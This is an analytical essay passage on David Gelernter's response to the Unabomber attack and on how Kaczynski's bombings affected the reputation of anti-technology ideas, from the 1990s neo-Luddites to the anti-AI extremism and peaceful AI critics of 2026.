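Much of Gelernter's anger in "Drawing Life" is directed at reporters. He had liked the ones he met before the bomb. When he came home from hospital in August 1993, he got up to a dozen calls an hour, cars from television stations drove up and down outside, and someone proposed that he appear on television the next day. He said that he could have put up with this, and he thought some of the reporters first-rate. He objected more to being treated as a victim. As he recalled it, a famous television presenter wrote that she wanted to make sure he got his fair share as a victim. He told C-SPAN that nobody would want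 to go through life as "Mr. Three Car Pile-up". In the book he argued that anyone who encourages a man to see himself as a victim is "piling bricks on his chest."

Schwartz quotes a note to colleagues from that August in which Gelernter called himself "the department's very own official terrorist bomb victim". He was joking among friends, and was entitled to do so without accepting the label "victim" from strangers.

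Gelernter also objected to how the press treated Kaczynski. After the arrest, a major news magazine called Kaczynski a "Mad Genius" in its cover story. Gelernter saw this as an attempt to abolish the idea of guilt, since people who call a criminal mad no longer have to judge him. He wrote that a society "too squeamish to call evil by its right name" throws away its best protection against murderers. Almost a year before the arrest, he had told Levy that he would not call the bomber insane, "merely ... evil in the unreconstructed sense."

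Kaczynski agreed with Gelernter on one point, that people should treat the bombings as the deliberate acts of someone responsible for them. He had fought his own lawyers over their plan to present him as mentally ill.

Gelernter's wider claim, that moral language protects a society from crime, is much weaker. Putting "mad" on a cover does not excuse anyone, and prosecutors still sought the death penalty. The American murder rate had also been falling for several years when the book appeared, although Gelernter held that the country had long ago lost its ability to condemn. Even *The Left's Favorite Killer* (1998), a sympathetic review in The Mises Review, questions his premise, asking, "Are we indifferent to terrorism?"

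### How intellectuals took over

Gelernter spends much of the book explaining this supposed indifference. Until the 1960s, he argued, elite colleges were partly finishing schools for future leaders from a Protestant upper class that broadly shared the outlook of ordinary Americans. Then admission by merit brought intellectuals to power in the colleges, and their graduates went on to run everything else. According to a review quoted in *The Remarkable David Gelernter* (Friedman, 2013), he accepted that the change had made America fairer. But he wrote that intellectuals prize tolerance so highly that it "comes pretty close to being the only virtue", and that they taught everyone else not to be "judgmental". He counted feminism among the results and accused it of teaching contempt for women who stay at home with their children.

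Gelernter connected this history to the attack by calling the blast "a re-enactment of a far bigger one a generation earlier". Cornwell (1998), in *Steeling beauty*, took him to mean that the Unabomber was a product of the 1960s. Gelernter denied this the next year, writing that it would have been "ludicrous" to blame intellectuals for the crimes and that he blamed them only for the country's response. He had invited the misreading, but his denial is believable because one event can re-enact another without being caused by it.

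The theory has little to support it. The American Prospect complained that Gelernter gave few details of how the takeover had happened and ignored technology's role in bringing a new class of educated workers to power, an odd omission for a computer scientist. Its more serious charge was antisemitism. Gelernter treated the end of limits on Jewish admissions after the Second World War as decisive, and called Jews a "dye marker" for tracing the new class as it rose. The American Prospect argued that this repeats the old story of an alien group corrupting a nation from within. Gelernter, an observant Jew, refused to discuss the accusation when a magazine reader made it. He was more open about the theory's other faults, calling it "too overloaded with passion to resemble any normal, proper theory" in the book and adding, "Maybe the whole thing is not good."

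### Whether the bomber's ideas deserve a hearing

Gelernter addressed this question most directly in *Unresolved Evil* (1998), an article for The Weekly Standard. He had learned that a Harvard literature course had put "Unabomber" on its reading list alongside Kant, Rousseau and Diderot. He was willing to read bad men, and had praised the books of Norman Mailer, who once stabbed his wife. He also accepted that some thinkers shared Kaczynski's opinions about technology. But he wrote that nobody serious had ever called those opinions new or the manifesto well argued. Kaczynski had therefore made the list "not despite his vicious crimes but because of them", and Harvard had given his ideas the attention he had bombed people to get.

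He compared Harvard's attitude with that of the French writer Laurent Tailhade, who was asked about an anarchist's bomb in the Chamber of Deputies in 1893 and replied, in effect, that the victims did not matter if the gesture was beautiful. In 2005 Gelernter also objected to a government plan to auction Kaczynski's papers to benefit his victims. He told the court that the auction could become a "P.R. bonanza" for Kaczynski, the Yale Daily News reported.

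Gelernter's account of how the manifesto became famous is hard to dispute, since Kaczynski himself had said that he killed people to get his message before the public. It is a less convincing reason to keep the text out of a classroom. Gelernter did not report how the Harvard course taught it, and a teacher can assign a document because it had consequences without endorsing it or its author. The objection also does not apply to the ideas themselves, which by Gelernter's own account other people had put forward without killing anyone.

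### The case for the death penalty

In January 1998 Gelernter flew to Sacramento to testify. He was sitting in court when Kaczynski announced that he had a serious disagreement with his lawyers, which halted the trial before it began. After the plea deal Gelernter wrote that the prosecutors had done their best and lost. He set out the general argument that April in the magazine Commentary, in an essay reprinted as Gelernter (1999), *What do Murderers Deserve?*

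Gelernter opened by contrasting Kaczynski, who had killed three people, had not repented and would live, with Karla Faye Tucker, whom Texas had just executed. Tucker had killed two people with a pickaxe and was said to have repented in prison. Gelernter wrote that to ask whether this was right, one has to know what executions are for. He argued that a community executes murderers to proclaim that murder is intolerable. In his view, an execution does this better than a prison sentence because it is permanent and leaves no room for equivocation. He rejected deterrence as the purpose because people who cared mainly about deterrence would want executions held in public. He also rejected revenge, because then the victim's relatives would choose the penalty, and someone who murdered a man without family or friends would go free.

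Gelernter thought life imprisonment might make the point well enough in a country where murder was rare. For the United States, he cited the criminologist John DiIulio's estimate that about 500,000 murderers, convicted and undetected, were living in American society. He argued that a country so casual about murder must not understate its condemnation. He conceded that America was doing a "disgracefully bad job" of administering the death penalty, but did not think this was a reason to stop. He would hesitate to execute a true penitent, but only one who had given up all legal attempts to overturn the conviction. In *Drawing Life* he had said he would spare Kaczynski only if the killer begged the dead men's families for forgiveness and planned to spend his life pleading with others to hate the evil he had embodied.

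The argument avoids the usual dispute over deterrence statistics, but it depends on the claim that only death is a strong enough proclamation. Gelernter undercut that claim himself in *Unresolved Evil*, published the same month, where he wrote that Kaczynski should have been condemned to death but that "whether the execution were ever carried out would barely have mattered." If the sentence alone makes the proclamation, its force does not come from the permanence of death, and it becomes harder to see why four life terms, handed down in open court to a man who had admitted everything, could not serve much the same purpose. The figure of 500,000 is also rough, since DiIulio introduced it with the words "one can guesstimate".

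### The reviews, and what the bomb changed

Critics of *Drawing Life* mostly objected to its politics. Kirkus Reviews (1997) called it a "peculiar rant" only tangentially about the bombing. The reviewer complained that Gelernter never identified the ruling intellectuals, apart from Norman Mailer and Betty Friedan, and that his generalisations did not withstand scrutiny. Joan Didion reviewed the book together with the manifesto in The New York Review of Books and, as Cornwell reported, thought that Gelernter was using his injury "as a peg on which to hang his many complaints" about modern life.

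John Attarian (1998), a freelance writer reviewing for the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market organisation, gave the book its warmest praise. He admired its lack of self-pity, shared Gelernter's view that Americans had stopped judging crime, and called the book "a splendid small jewel". Bass, in *The Unabomber's un-victim speaks out*, almost entirely ignored the politics and read it as a memoir of loss. He singled out the wedding ring Gelernter could no longer wear, which his wife had put in the spice box the family used to mark the end of the Sabbath. Publishers Weekly expected many readers to disagree vigorously with the opinions and hoped they would not miss the subtler story of recovery. That seems the fairest of these verdicts, since Gelernter is more reliable on his own recovery than on the history of American universities.

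Kirkus also said that Gelernter seemed to have held every opinion in the book for decades, except for his low view of reporters. PBS's *Judaism*, by contrast, said that he "emerged" from the bombing as an impassioned conservative critic. Kirkus was closer to the truth, though some of the evidence is Gelernter's own description, after the bombing, of his younger self. He told C-SPAN that he had always favoured the death penalty for murderers. Levy reported that Gelernter's outrage at crime and national decline predated the attack, and that burglaries and street crime had helped drive him out of New Haven. In *Drawing Life*, Gelernter gave his dislike of intellectuals as one reason he had gone into computing.

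Kirkus overlooked a few changes in Gelernter. He had barely spoken to a police officer before 1993, but he came to admire the FBI agents on the case because they seemed to hate crime and talked to him as an adult. He may well have held something like his theory of the intellectuals before the bombing, but he said the press's behaviour made him "rethink everything" he knew about American culture.

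In hospital after the bombing, Gelernter decided that whatever talent he had was not really in technology, and afterwards he devoted himself mainly to painting and writing. Kaczynski had thus partly drawn one computer scientist away from the field. But Gelernter went on teaching at Yale, and in 1994 he published the idea for Lifestreams, a system that replaces the files and folders on a computer with a single stream of documents in chronological order.

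## What the bombings did to the reputation of anti-technology ideas

Gelernter thought the bombs had won Kaczynski a respectful audience. Critics of technology feared in 1995 that people would now associate their arguments with a murderer. Both could be right, since Kaczynski's name could repel some readers and attract others. Researchers on terrorism have since worried that he set an example for later attackers.

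### Guilt by association

Kirkpatrick Sale had more to lose than most critics of technology because he was among the best-known "neo-Luddites". In 1995 he published a history of the original Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. The FBI asked him to review the bomber's manuscript, according to The Nation's *April 3, 1996* (2015). His essay on it, "Is There Method in His Madness?", reached newsstands in that magazine just as The Washington Post printed the manifesto.

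Sale defended much of the message but rejected the methods. He called the bomber a rational man and agreed that reform could not change the direction of a society, but he could not work out what kind of revolution Kaczynski wanted. In places Kaczynski wrote that it might need no violence and could consist of a "massive change of attitudes toward technology". Sale found this peculiar from someone who had been killing people for the cause, and pointed out that the manifesto's models included the French and Russian revolutions. *Heed the Message, Not the Messenger* (1995), an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, took a similar position the day after the manifesto was published. It agreed that industrial society was heading for disaster, but said that very few people shared the bomber's belief that killing could bring it down.

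Others on the left rejected him. A few weeks before Sale's essay, Alexander Cockburn's column "Unabummer" in The Nation condemned the bomber's "homicidal political nuttiness" and blamed an irrational streak in American anarchism. In *Whose Unabomber?*, an essay in The Anarchist Library, the anarchist John Zerzan attacked both Cockburn and the professors who had told The Washington Post that the manifesto was unoriginal. Zerzan objected to the bombs mainly because a parcel might kill a child or a postal worker, which fell well short of rejecting violence.

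In *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, written for the anti-technology paper Fifth Estate, Fulano (1996) took a position between these two. He borrowed a line recommending "not … to destroy what exists but to preserve what is perishing", and asked the state not to execute Kaczynski. He also complained that Americans reviled a man who had killed three people while they gave parades to General Colin Powell, who had overseen the 1991 war against Iraq. Sale and other neo-Luddites met at a Quaker meeting house in Ohio in April 1996, soon after Kaczynski's arrest, and described their movement as one of passive resistance.

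Opponents of environmentalism ignored such distinctions. Ron Arnold, a campaigner against environmental regulation, put "The World of the Unabomber" in the subtitle of his 1997 book on eco-terrorism. Fleming lists Arnold among the writers who treat Kaczynski as a typical eco-terrorist, and calls the case one of very few plausible examples of terrorism with an environmental motive. Because there are so few examples, anyone who wants to show that environmentalists kill people has a strong reason to count Kaczynski as an environmentalist.

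The crudest attempt to discredit a view by linking it to Kaczynski came in May 2012, when the Heartland Institute, a Chicago think tank that disputes mainstream climate science, put his face on a billboard beside an expressway. The caption had him say he still believed in global warming and ask drivers whether they did. Kaczynski had mentioned the greenhouse effect only in passing in the manifesto. The billboard did more harm to Heartland than to climate scientists. Heartland took it down within about a day, after its own allies complained, and several corporate donors left.

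Critics of technology already had a bad name before Kaczynski's manifesto was published in 1995. In 1985, Philadelphia police dropped a bomb on the house of MOVE, a radical Black group that rejected much of modern technology, and killed eleven people. Literary Hub's *“Technophobe!” A Short History of An Insult* describes how newspapers had portrayed the members as savages who cleaned their teeth with roots, and how commentators had attributed their refusal of Western technology to fear.

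Opinion polls can't show how much Kaczynski further damaged the reputation of anti-technology ideas, because pollsters would have had to ask the same question before and after 1995, and the recent figures start decades too late. The *Chapman Survey of American Fears* found in 2025 that 49.2 per cent of respondents were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people at work, but it has no figure for that question even for 2024. Any embarrassment Kaczynski attached to opposing new technology isn't stopping many people now. Gallup reported in May 2026 that about seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their area, according to PJ Media's *Law Enforcement Is Warning of 'Anti-Tech Extremism'* (2026).

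### Readers and viewers

Kaczynski said that he killed to get his message read, and his essay probably did need the bombs to find a large audience. After The Washington Post printed it, the essay drew readers who would not normally have opened a long anonymous tract, and some of them took it seriously.

James Q. Wilson, a conservative political scientist known for his work on crime, wrote about Kaczynski's manifesto in The New York Times in January 1998, while the court was still considering Kaczynski's mental state. He found the argument calm, clear and carefully built, and wrote that if a madman had produced it, then Rousseau, Thomas Paine and Marx were hardly saner. Wilson was judging Kaczynski's sanity and did not recommend his conclusions.

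Alston Chase wrote in The Atlantic in June 2000 that the ideas in Kaczynski's manifesto were common among educated Americans, which alarmed him. He thought the manifesto was the work of neither a genius nor a maniac, and he traced its ideas partly to the gloom about science and progress that Harvard had taught its students in the 1950s. His account is the least flattering to Kaczynski, because it presents him as having killed for ideas he picked up as an undergraduate.

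Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, went furthest in accepting part of Kaczynski's argument. In April 2000 he published an essay in Wired called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He had read a long passage about intelligent machines in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and learned only when he turned the page that Kaczynski had written it. Kaczynski argued that if people let the machines make all the decisions, they would come to depend on them so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. If people kept control, a small elite would hold it and would no longer need anyone else.

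Joy called the bombings murderous and Kaczynski criminally insane. He described Gelernter as a friend and a brilliant visionary, and wrote that he could easily have been the next target himself. He still saw some merit in the passage. Joy wanted scientists and governments to agree to give up the most dangerous research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics but leave the rest of industrial society standing, which Kaczynski had declared impossible.

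Joy was impressed by the passage's reasoning before he knew that Kaczynski had written it, so the bombings did not influence his first judgment. He admitted that learning who the author was made the merit harder to acknowledge. Yet without the bombings, Kurzweil would probably not have had the passage to quote.

Fleming's 2021 study suggests that Kaczynski's ideas did not need the bombings to reach readers. Using archives that include footnotes Kaczynski left out of the published manifesto, Fleming traced its main ideas to three authors. Much of its account of technology as a system came from a 1954 book by the French philosopher Jacques Ellul. The British zoologist Desmond Morris had written about "survival-substitute activities", which became Kaczynski's "surrogate activities". The "power process" combines another of Morris's ideas with the American psychologist Martin Seligman's work on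 learned helplessness. All three had found publishers without violence, and Morris was a bestselling author.

In 1995 Zerzan disputed professors' claims that the manifesto was old hat. He wrote that Ellul and writers like him were "unknown" and "not part of accepted, respectable discourse", so the professors were pretending that a debate had taken place when it never had. He exaggerated, since Ellul's book had been available in English since 1964, but no newspaper had ever published Ellul's work in a special supplement, as one did with the manifesto. The bombings brought the manifesto a mass readership, but they were not needed to get its ideas into print.

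People still read the manifesto. Barnett (2015), in *20 Years Later*, judged that the internet had given it a wider audience among current and would-be extremists than it had when it first appeared. Sagar (2026), in *Ted Kaczynski's deadly rationalism*, calls it "surely one of the most widely read political texts" since *The Communist Manifesto*, but this is a guess that his evidence, Amazon sales and thousands of admiring reviews, cannot establish. He also reports that in November 2026, after the AI system Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, one of Kaczynski's letters went viral because it had predicted that AI would end human-centred mathematics.

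Interest in Kaczynski may be larger than interest in the ideas. Netflix's film *Unabomber* became the most-watched film on the service within days of its release in autumn 2026, despite poor reviews. Jonathan Epstein, whose father Charles, a Down syndrome researcher, lost three fingers to the bomb of June 1993, had objected as soon as the trailer appeared. He told TMZ, a celebrity news site, that the film "popularizes and risks normalizing terrorism by those that feel disenfranchised" (*Unabomber Victim's Son Blasts Netflix For New Movie*, 2026). He complained that it used psychological experiments Kaczynski had taken part in to excuse his crimes, although Kaczynski had pleaded guilty and never used an insanity defence. He added that Kaczynski had attacked people without understanding their work.

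Jamie Gehring, who grew up next door to Kaczynski in Montana, also disliked the film's search for whatever had "made" him, and wrote in Salon that no single moment had. She describes a neighbour who poisoned her dog and threatened her little sister. Epstein's fear that the film will make terrorism seem normal is harder to assess, because viewing figures measure curiosity, not approval. Gelernter had made a similar complaint about the magazine covers of 1996.

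### Later attacks

Mauro Lubrano, who teaches international relations at the University of Bath, makes the fullest case that Kaczynski became a model. In *Stop the Machines*, Lubrano (2025) describes anti-technology extremism as a loose current with no organisation, whose followers see technology as a single connected "megamachine" that cannot be reformed, only destroyed. He finds it among anarchists who favour sabotage, "eco-extremists" who attack people in nature's name, and eco-fascists who believe that technology cuts a race off from its land. These groups would otherwise be enemies. Lubrano writes that Kaczynski "looms large" in all of them as a source of both a critique and a "blueprint for violence". He also calls the current a fringe movement that is unlikely to threaten society's existence. Jordyn Abrams, a researcher on extremism at George Washington University, goes a little further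 and calls Kaczynski the movement's "ideological forefather" in GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026).

Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, copied passages of Kaczynski's manifesto into his own, though he was more interested in its criticism of leftists than of technology. Jacobin's *The Anti-Tech Backlash Is Going to Grow Stronger* (2025) recounts that a month later a mail bomb injured two scientists at a technical university in Monterrey, Mexico, perforating the lung of one. The group Individualists Tending toward the Wild claimed responsibility. Its early statements drew heavily on Kaczynski, but it later abandoned his goal of revolution.

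Luigi Mangione, charged with shooting the health-insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024, had reviewed the manifesto online that January. He gave it four stars out of five but wrote that Kaczynski was rightly in prison. According to Sagar, Mangione complained in his private journals that Kaczynski's indiscriminate killing would put off "normies", and concluded that an attacker should choose targets carefully. This is the clearest case of someone drawing lessons in method from the bombings, although the lessons were mostly about what to avoid, and a health insurer is an unlikely target for an opponent of technology. Sagar doubts that anyone will ever know how much Kaczynski influenced him.

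There is less evidence about the attacks of 2026. The table covers incidents that *A Silent Escalation* (Lubrano, June 2026) and *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, June 2026) connect with hostility to technology.

| 2026 | Incident | Link to Kaczynski |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Saboteurs from Vulkangruppe burn power cables in Berlin and leave thousands without electricity | None reported |
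| Around the start of April | Italian police detain an anarcho-primitivist in Rome who allegedly planned attacks and ran an Instagram page with over 200,000 followers | Alleged direct influence |
| 6 April | Someone fires 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a councilman who backed a data centre, and leaves a note reading "No Data Centers" | None reported |
| 6 April | Anarchists allegedly sabotage electrical facilities near Bourges, France | None reported |
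| 10 April | Daniel Moreno-Gama allegedly throws a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, head of the AI company OpenAI | Only a comparison by researchers |
| June | The FBI announces that it has stopped a plot to attack an event at the White House with explosive drones; one suspect had been in touch with a group angry about data centres, among other things | None reported |

Only the Rome case involves an allegation, still unproven, that Kaczynski himself inspired the suspect. Commentators most often compare the attack on Altman's home to the Unabomber's, because Moreno-Gama was reportedly carrying the names and home addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. But Lubrano reports that Mangione inspired Moreno-Gama, which would make Kaczynski an indirect influence at most. The reported motives also differ. Moreno-Gama wrote that the race to build advanced AI would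 probably end in human extinction, whereas Kaczynski chiefly feared that people would survive without freedom.

These attacks also have a good explanation that hardly involves Kaczynski. *Beyond Misuse* (2026), which cites him only as a historical parallel, argues that AI spreads decisions over so many people and systems that someone who loses a job or a benefit can find nobody to blame. Their anger may then fall on a visible target, such as a chief executive, a councillor or a data centre. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, the scholar behind this theory, adds that extremists do not need theorists to call for violence against AI "because the tech CEOs are doing a pretty good case", according to AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change* (2026). He means the executives' warnings that their products could transform or destroy civilisation. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing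 to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports a related worry that talk of AI as inevitable makes people desperate. Kaczynski had criticised Gelernter for the same kind of claim in 1995.

Abrams quotes a 2026 survey study in Terrorism and Political Violence, which found a "robust association" between American adults' fear of technology and their support for political violence. This does not show that fear of technology leads to violence. People who distrust every institution may both fear technology and excuse violence, and people who already favour violence may be more easily frightened. Supporting violence in a survey is also very different from committing it.

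Support for political violence in general, however, appears to have fallen in 2026. Dolan (2026), in *Support for political violence drops across the board*, reports a survey in which Americans' willingness to commit physical harm fell across the political spectrum before the midterm elections. The UC Davis Centers for Violence Prevention's *Political Violence* page lists a preprint with the same result for the middle of the year, when opposition to data centres was widespread. If fear of technology were pushing large numbers of Americans towards violence, those figures would probably show some sign of it. They don't rule out a handful of attackers, though, and Kaczynski carried out all sixteen of his bombings alone.

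### Peaceful critics of AI

Sagar makes the sharpest recent comparison with Kaczynski, writing that something has "gone seriously wrong" with any worldview "only a few premises away" from the Unabomber's. But counting premises is a poor test. Joy agreed with a whole page of Kaczynski, yet he proposed international agreements. The two men differ over whether killing researchers is permissible or useful, and a person can reject that premise while accepting the rest of the argument.

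Campaigners against AI tend to reject violence. Pause AI, which wants governments to halt the most advanced development, requires its protesters to stay peaceful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who thinks that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, has said that attacks on individuals would be useless as well as wrong, because other companies and countries would carry on with the work. The same objection applies to the bombing of Gelernter. Yudkowsky thinks the danger is far greater than Kaczynski did, but he wants a treaty between governments rather than attacks.

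Anti-Tech Revolution, a movement founded in Europe in 2022, takes its name from one of Kaczynski's books and wants to dismantle the technological system altogether, but by legal and non-violent means. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, distinguishes it from violent extremism, as it does Pause AI and a similar group, Stop AI. A critic could reply that dismantling industrial society would cause enormous suffering even if done lawfully, which is a serious objection to the movement's goal but does not make its members terrorists.

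American police may be less careful. PJ Media quotes a WIRED report that described a national shift towards surveillance of a "worryingly broad category" of people and activities. The report was based on more than 1,000 pages of unpublished documents from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and regional intelligence centres. Abrams writes that officers have begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible threat to national security. The attacks of 2026 probably explain this better than any memory of Kaczynski, but it affects peaceful critics in the way the neo-Luddites feared in 1995. Abrams wants the police to look for signs of violent intent and leave other opponents alone. Lubrano agrees, and warns that treating ordinary worries about jobs, water or safety as extremism would help the most radical factions recruit.
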